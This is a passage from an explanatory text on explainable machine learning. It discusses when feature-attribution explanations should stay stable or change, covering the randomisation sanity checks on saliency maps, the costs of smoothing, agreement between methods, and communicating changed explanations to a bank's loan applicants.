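Models A and B give the same scores as long as income equals deposits, so it doesn't matter which one the bank uses. But if a new group of customers keeps its savings at other banks, an applicant with an income of 1 and deposits of 0.5 gets a score of 2 from A and 1 from B. The models' gradients already differed when their predictions were identical. Disagreement between the explanations of equally accurate models can therefore be a warning that their predictions will diverge when the data change.

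Hornischer also suggests treating a model's weights and its input as one combined state. A behaviour is then robust if it survives small changes to either. This puts input stability and retraining stability in one framework, much as the target-and-modifier account does. The framework also leads to an impossibility result. If a behaviour must survive every change smaller than some fixed amount wherever it occurs, and small steps between realistic inputs can connect any two of them, then the behaviour must occur for all of those inputs or for none.

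Hornischer proves this for a model's classifications and sketches how the argument extends to explainability. For example, an explainer might rank income first for one applicant. Any other applicant can be reached from that one in steps below the limit. If a test never allows the top feature to change between close neighbours, income has to stay first at every step. An explainer can therefore pass the test everywhere only if it gives all applicants the same top feature. Scores don't have this problem because they can change a little at each step. Hornischer considers a probabilistic definition more promising. For explanations, it would mean that *most* similar applicants have the same top feature.

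### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists have long distinguished changes to the training data from changes to the input. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) call a training procedure stable if removing any one training example changes the loss on every possible case by at most a small amount. They use this stability to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data.

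Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, limit the same gap without removing any examples. They divide all possible cases into K groups and call the procedure robust if a new case always has nearly the same loss as a training example in the same group. If the losses differ by at most ε within a group and never exceed M, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

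This is ε + 0.12 with 10,000 training examples, 100 groups, losses between 0 and 1, and a probability of 95%. They use "stability" for changes to the training set and "robustness" for changes to the case, as Meyer and colleagues do.

Neither definition covers explanations. Suppose every applicant's income equals her deposits, and removing one training example makes the procedure switch from model A to model B. The loss doesn't change for anyone, so the switch counts as perfectly stable, but every gradient changes by 2.83.

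For some procedures, the proof of stability shows more than the definition requires. With linear models and weight decay, the standard proof first shows that removing one of n examples changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1/n, and then uses this to show that the loss barely changes. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the first step also proves that the explanation is stable. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the weights in a more complicated way, so a similar proof also has to limit how fast the gradient changes as the weights change.

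Researchers have also used this idea to evaluate explainers. Jyoti and colleagues describe a method by Fel and colleagues that divides a dataset into parts and trains several models, leaving out a different part each time. With five parts, any two models share three-quarters of their training data, so their training sets differ much more than those in Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition. The method then compares the models' explanations of the same image. The explanations should be similar if both models classify the image correctly and different if only one does, because in the second case the models presumably relied on different evidence. An explainer that ignores the model would pass the first test and fail the second.

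## When an explanation ought to change

An explainer that outputs "income" for every applicant gets a perfect score on every stability test, but it is useless. A faithful explainer will sometimes score worse, because its explanations should change when the model treats two similar applicants differently or relies on different features after retraining.

For SHAP, we can calculate the least that an explanation has to change. Suppose retraining changes an applicant's prediction by Δ and leaves the average prediction where it was. Her d scores add up to the gap between the two, so the changes in them must add up to Δ, and

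‖e(x; f₂) − e(x; f₁)‖ ≥ |Δ|/√d

With four features and a drop of 0.6 in her prediction, the old and new explanations must be at least 0.3 apart. A bank could keep the distance below 0.2 only by giving her an explanation with wrong scores. The same limit applies to two applicants under one model, where Δ is the difference between their predictions. Gradients have no such minimum, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change any slope.

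Some explanations change too little. Schuster and Boge cite an example from Cynthia Rudin in which two radically different predictions have nearly identical saliency maps.

### The randomisation test

In most stability tests, a change in the explanation counts against the explainer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test in which staying the same counts as failure:

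1. Explain a trained network's prediction for an image.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, and explain the same image again.
3. Work backwards through the network in this way until all its weights are random.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original map.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so randomising a trained network's weights should change any saliency map that depends on what the network learned. Another version of this test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, to see which layers affect the map.

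"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods on a large image classifier, Inception v3, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method works like the gradient, but it discards negative values whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU unit.

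The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single layer of small filters. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern of active units changes at an edge. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filters are random. Someone who sees a bird's outline in such a map may easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

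The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new scores stayed high. But when the comparison included the scores' signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks had to memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. If an explainer gives the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or shuffled ones, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

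They call both tests "sanity checks" and say they don't intend them as a verdict on existing methods. A method that fails is unsuitable for tasks that depend on what the model has learned, such as finding its mistakes. It may still show something about the network's architecture, which stays the same when the weights are randomized.

### The test on global curves

In the experiment with noisy weights from the previous section, Baniecki and colleagues applied a version of this test to curves that describe a whole model. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weights of pretrained networks, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and averaged the results over 20 repeats. Accumulated local effects often changed much less than partial dependence did, and they count this smaller change as a failure.

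A nearly unchanged explanation might not always be a failure. Suppose the noise raises nearly everyone's predicted probability from 0.3 to 0.9, and income makes little difference before or after. The partial dependence curve for income rises by about 0.6. The accumulated local effects curve adds up slopes, so it stays nearly flat, and it barely moves unless the software adds the average prediction back. A nearly unchanged curve would then correctly describe the effect of income in both networks. To tell whether the explainer has failed, one would need to compare the change in its curve with the change in the model's slopes.

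### Disputes over the test

The most detailed criticism of randomisation tests comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer, both did badly under randomisation. But both did much better than gradients when Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 images with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Binder and several co-authors had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but their objections can be checked independently.

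One objection is that noise passes the test. A common way to compare two maps, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. An explainer that outputs random numbers has a covariance of about 0 with its own previous output, so it does extremely well in this test while ignoring the model completely. Gradients in ReLU networks are themselves rather noisy, which may be part of the reason why they pass.

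The other objection is that a network with some random layers still behaves partly like the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose there are equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and each strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one. With random weights, the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong ones.

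Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. Suppose a model outputs 3 × income + w × deposits, and only w is randomised. The gradient for income is 3 before and after, and an explainer should report 3 both times. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer. The network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map hardly changed.

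Other critics question the choice of comparison and task. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that integrated gradients passes the test if one compares signed scores, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' own figures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Yona and Greenfeld, uses images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good map should highlight a different object for each network. The maps from both the gradient and guided backpropagation did this, and they also differed from the maps for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

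Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should change when a change in the weights changes the model's behaviour. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, though even a pass or fail is hard to interpret without also checking how much the model's behaviour changed.

The blurring test has weaknesses too, since it uses unrealistic images and the results depend on how one covers the patches. It also can't show that a method responds to the particular model. Covering an object's edges probably lowers the accuracy of most image classifiers, so an edge detector, which ignores the model, might still score quite well on the test.

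### When stability costs faithfulness

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) argue that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gives robust explanations without further adjustment. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel, a weighting function that blends nearby inputs, makes explanations strictly more robust. But the explanations may then become less faithful, which they prove for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support these findings.

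A model's robustness makes its explanations stable only if "robust" is defined strictly. Robust decisions don't guarantee steady gradients, as the previous section's example, x + 0.01 sin(100x), showed. Making the model robust also doesn't remove the noise from LIME's random sampling.

The same function shows what smoothing costs. With noise of standard deviation σ and enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average is

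1 + e^(−(100σ)²/2) · cos(100x)

The error in the table is the largest difference between this average and the model's actual gradient.

| σ | Range of the explanation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 to 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.99 |

As the range shrinks, the error grows. But the smoothed gradient is also the exact gradient of a smoothed model that averages f over the same noise. The two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01. SmoothGrad's explanation is both stable and correct if the bank uses the smoothed model to make its decisions, but if it keeps the original, the explanation describes a model the bank doesn't use.

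Smoothing the model therefore avoids the loss of faithfulness, but it can change decisions. The network in the earlier example approves incomes above $50,000 except those between $58,000 and $62,000. Averaging its decisions over noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 gives an applicant on $60,000 a score of about 0.67 instead of 0, so the bank would approve her if its cut-off is 0.5. That is probably an improvement if the network learned to reject those incomes from a few odd cases in the training data, but it would be a mistake if the abrupt change were intentional, as with a minimum age for borrowing.

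Smoothing an explanation can improve both its stability and its faithfulness, as it did on MNIST. In an appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), Yeh and colleagues define "robust infidelity" as the worst infidelity for inputs close to x. When an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the difference between the two sensitivities sets a minimum for this error. Removing the excess sensitivity can therefore make the explanation more faithful. Stability and faithfulness start to conflict when the remaining changes in the explanation reflect real changes in the model.

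Experiments on stabilising the explainer give mixed results, partly because researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) applies a stabilising procedure called MeTFA to existing explainers. MeTFA slightly worsened the results of the image explainers Score-CAM and RISE on two standard tests, which add or remove the highest-scoring pixels and track the model's output. A score combining the two tests stayed about the same. Results were much better with MeTFA on "robust" versions of the tests, but the same paper introduced those versions.

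Some researchers change the model instead. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that explanations of more robust text classifiers scored better for faithfulness, but acknowledges that the scores may not fully capture faithfulness and that the link still lacks a theoretical explanation. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues train a model so that its top-k features stay the same. They argue that distances between feature scores don't match what people notice, and that adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Because their training changes the model itself, its explanations can be both stable and faithful. SmoothGrad's high scores after retraining are harder to interpret, because Meyer and colleagues didn't check its faithfulness.

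### Real patterns and three purposes

By the standard used so far, an explanation ought to change whenever the model does. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, instead considers whether an explanation reflects a pattern in the world. An explanation is robust in this sense if several partly independent routes, such as different models or explainers, lead to it. On this view, robustness matters to the extent that we want to find real patterns.

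When income and deposits are interchangeable, for example, an explanation that names income can be faithful to the model in use, but it isn't evidence that income matters more than deposits in the world. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model uses race. The answer depends only on the model in use, and the bank cannot defend that model by pointing to an equally accurate one that ignores race. Hancox-Li cites a study by Dong and Rudin of models that are about equally accurate on the COMPAS data. The models that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An explanation averaged over all of them could hide a model that relies heavily on race, so the auditor should want the explanation to change from model to model.

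Agreement matters more if the auditor also examines how the bank chose its model. Hancox-Li warns of a moral hazard, since an organisation with several accurate models can choose the one with the most acceptable explanation. The danger also exists with a single model, as Lakkaraju and Bastani showed by generating several explanations of one that predicts whether to release defendants on bail. Participants found explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable, although all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well. Hancox-Li concludes that accountability has to cover how a model is developed as well as the finished model.

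Hancox-Li argues that people tend to take an explanation as a justification, and that giving a loan applicant the reason from only one of a hundred equally good models, without mentioning the others, miseducates her. This is a good reason to mention the other models, but to contest a refusal she still needs the explanation of the model that made it. If she wants to apply again next year, it becomes more useful to know which features really predict repayment, because those are more likely to matter to the next model.

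Errors in her data are another reason to want stability. If the bank records her income as $40,900 when it is $41,100, and the explanation differs between those two incomes, the one she receives may be faithful to the model but wrong for her. Hancox-Li uses measurement error to criticise LIME and SHAP for changing too much between similar inputs. The criticism is fair if the explanation is meant as advice. But an auditor might want to see those changes, because they could show that the model itself is erratic.

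The argument is strongest when the purpose is to learn about the data. A doctor might use a model's explanations to look for possible causes of a disease, but if those causes depend on the choice of model, they are a poor guide to which experiment to run. Subhash and colleagues point out that scientists may tolerate false leads, which they can rule out later, better than missed discoveries. This is a reason to report how important each feature is across many good models, as Hancox-Li also suggests, rather than keep only the features that are important in every model.

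Even perfect agreement between explanations of different models shows only that a pattern exists in the data. If loan officers unfairly refused women in the past, every accurate model of their decisions might rely on gender or on features that stand in for it. That pattern would reflect how the loan officers made decisions, not who repays.

### Agreement between methods

The correct explanation of a neural network's prediction is usually unknown, so an explainer can't be checked against it. Schuster and Boge (2025) propose agreement between methods as a criterion for trusting an explanation. They draw on the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If saliency maps, LIME and SHAP have different weaknesses but all give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

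Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. A method with five steps, each with an independent 5% chance of error, goes wrong about 23% of the time. If three such methods are independent of one another, all three go wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if they share a faulty step, they can all fail together, so their agreement adds little evidence.

LIME and SHAP both test the model on altered inputs that may be unrealistic, which is why Slack and colleagues' discriminatory models could fool both. Two methods whose explanations don't depend on the model can also agree if both mostly detect edges.

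This is why Schuster and Boge want each method to pass their test of explanation method robustness first, which requires different explanations for different cases. Without that requirement, a method could pass the test while giving the same explanation for two nearly identical images with different predictions, which would hide the model's vulnerability to attack. The randomisation test checks part of this requirement, but LIME and SHAP could both pass it and still fail on Slack and colleagues' models, so it doesn't solve the problem of shared errors.

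Disagreement between explanation methods can also mislead, because both methods may be correct but measure different things. In a linear loan model, an applicant with exactly average income gets a SHAP score of 0 for income, while the gradient for income may be larger than for any other feature. Schuster and Boge allow for this by comparing only methods with the same goal, but people may not notice when goals differ.

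*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that some findings should hold across different interpretations even when researchers haven't defined precisely what they want to measure. Schuster and Boge are more cautious. They present no new experiments and note that existing studies show only that failing their criteria makes explanations less trustworthy. Researchers don't yet know how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct, but they could test this on models with known explanations.

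### Telling people that an explanation has changed

Suppose the bank told an applicant in January that her income was too low, and in July that her credit score was the problem. In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) assume that people expect a human's explanations to be fairly consistent over time. They suggest ways to keep a system's explanations consistent, or to point out when and why an earlier explanation seems to conflict with a current decision.

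The bank first needs to find out what changed. It can run the explainer again on her January file with the old model, then replace her file, the background data and the model one at a time. If repeated runs on the same file and model give different reasons, the bank should fix the explainer before it tells her anything. If new background data changed the reasons, the bank can tell her that it is now comparing her with different people. If the new model changed them, the bank can tell her that it has updated its model and that her credit score now counts for more.

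Keeping the explanation consistent is harmless when several explanations are about equally faithful. If income has an attribution of −0.31 and credit score has −0.30 in January, and the two values are swapped in July, the bank can name both features each time. But if income no longer affects the new model's output, repeating January's explanation would be false, and the applicant might spend another year trying to raise her income.

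She most needs an explicit notice if she has acted on the old explanation, because without one she may think that she misunderstood it or that the bank misled her. The notice would come too late to save her the effort, so the bank could also help by warning her in January that the model may change before she applies again.

More information might reduce an applicant's trust. Hancox-Li reports that when Lakkaraju and Bastani let people explore several explanations of the same model, most didn't trust the tool. Distrust could be a reasonable reaction to explanations that conflict for no apparent reason. But an applicant who learns that the bank has replaced its model can see why the explanations conflict, so she might react differently.
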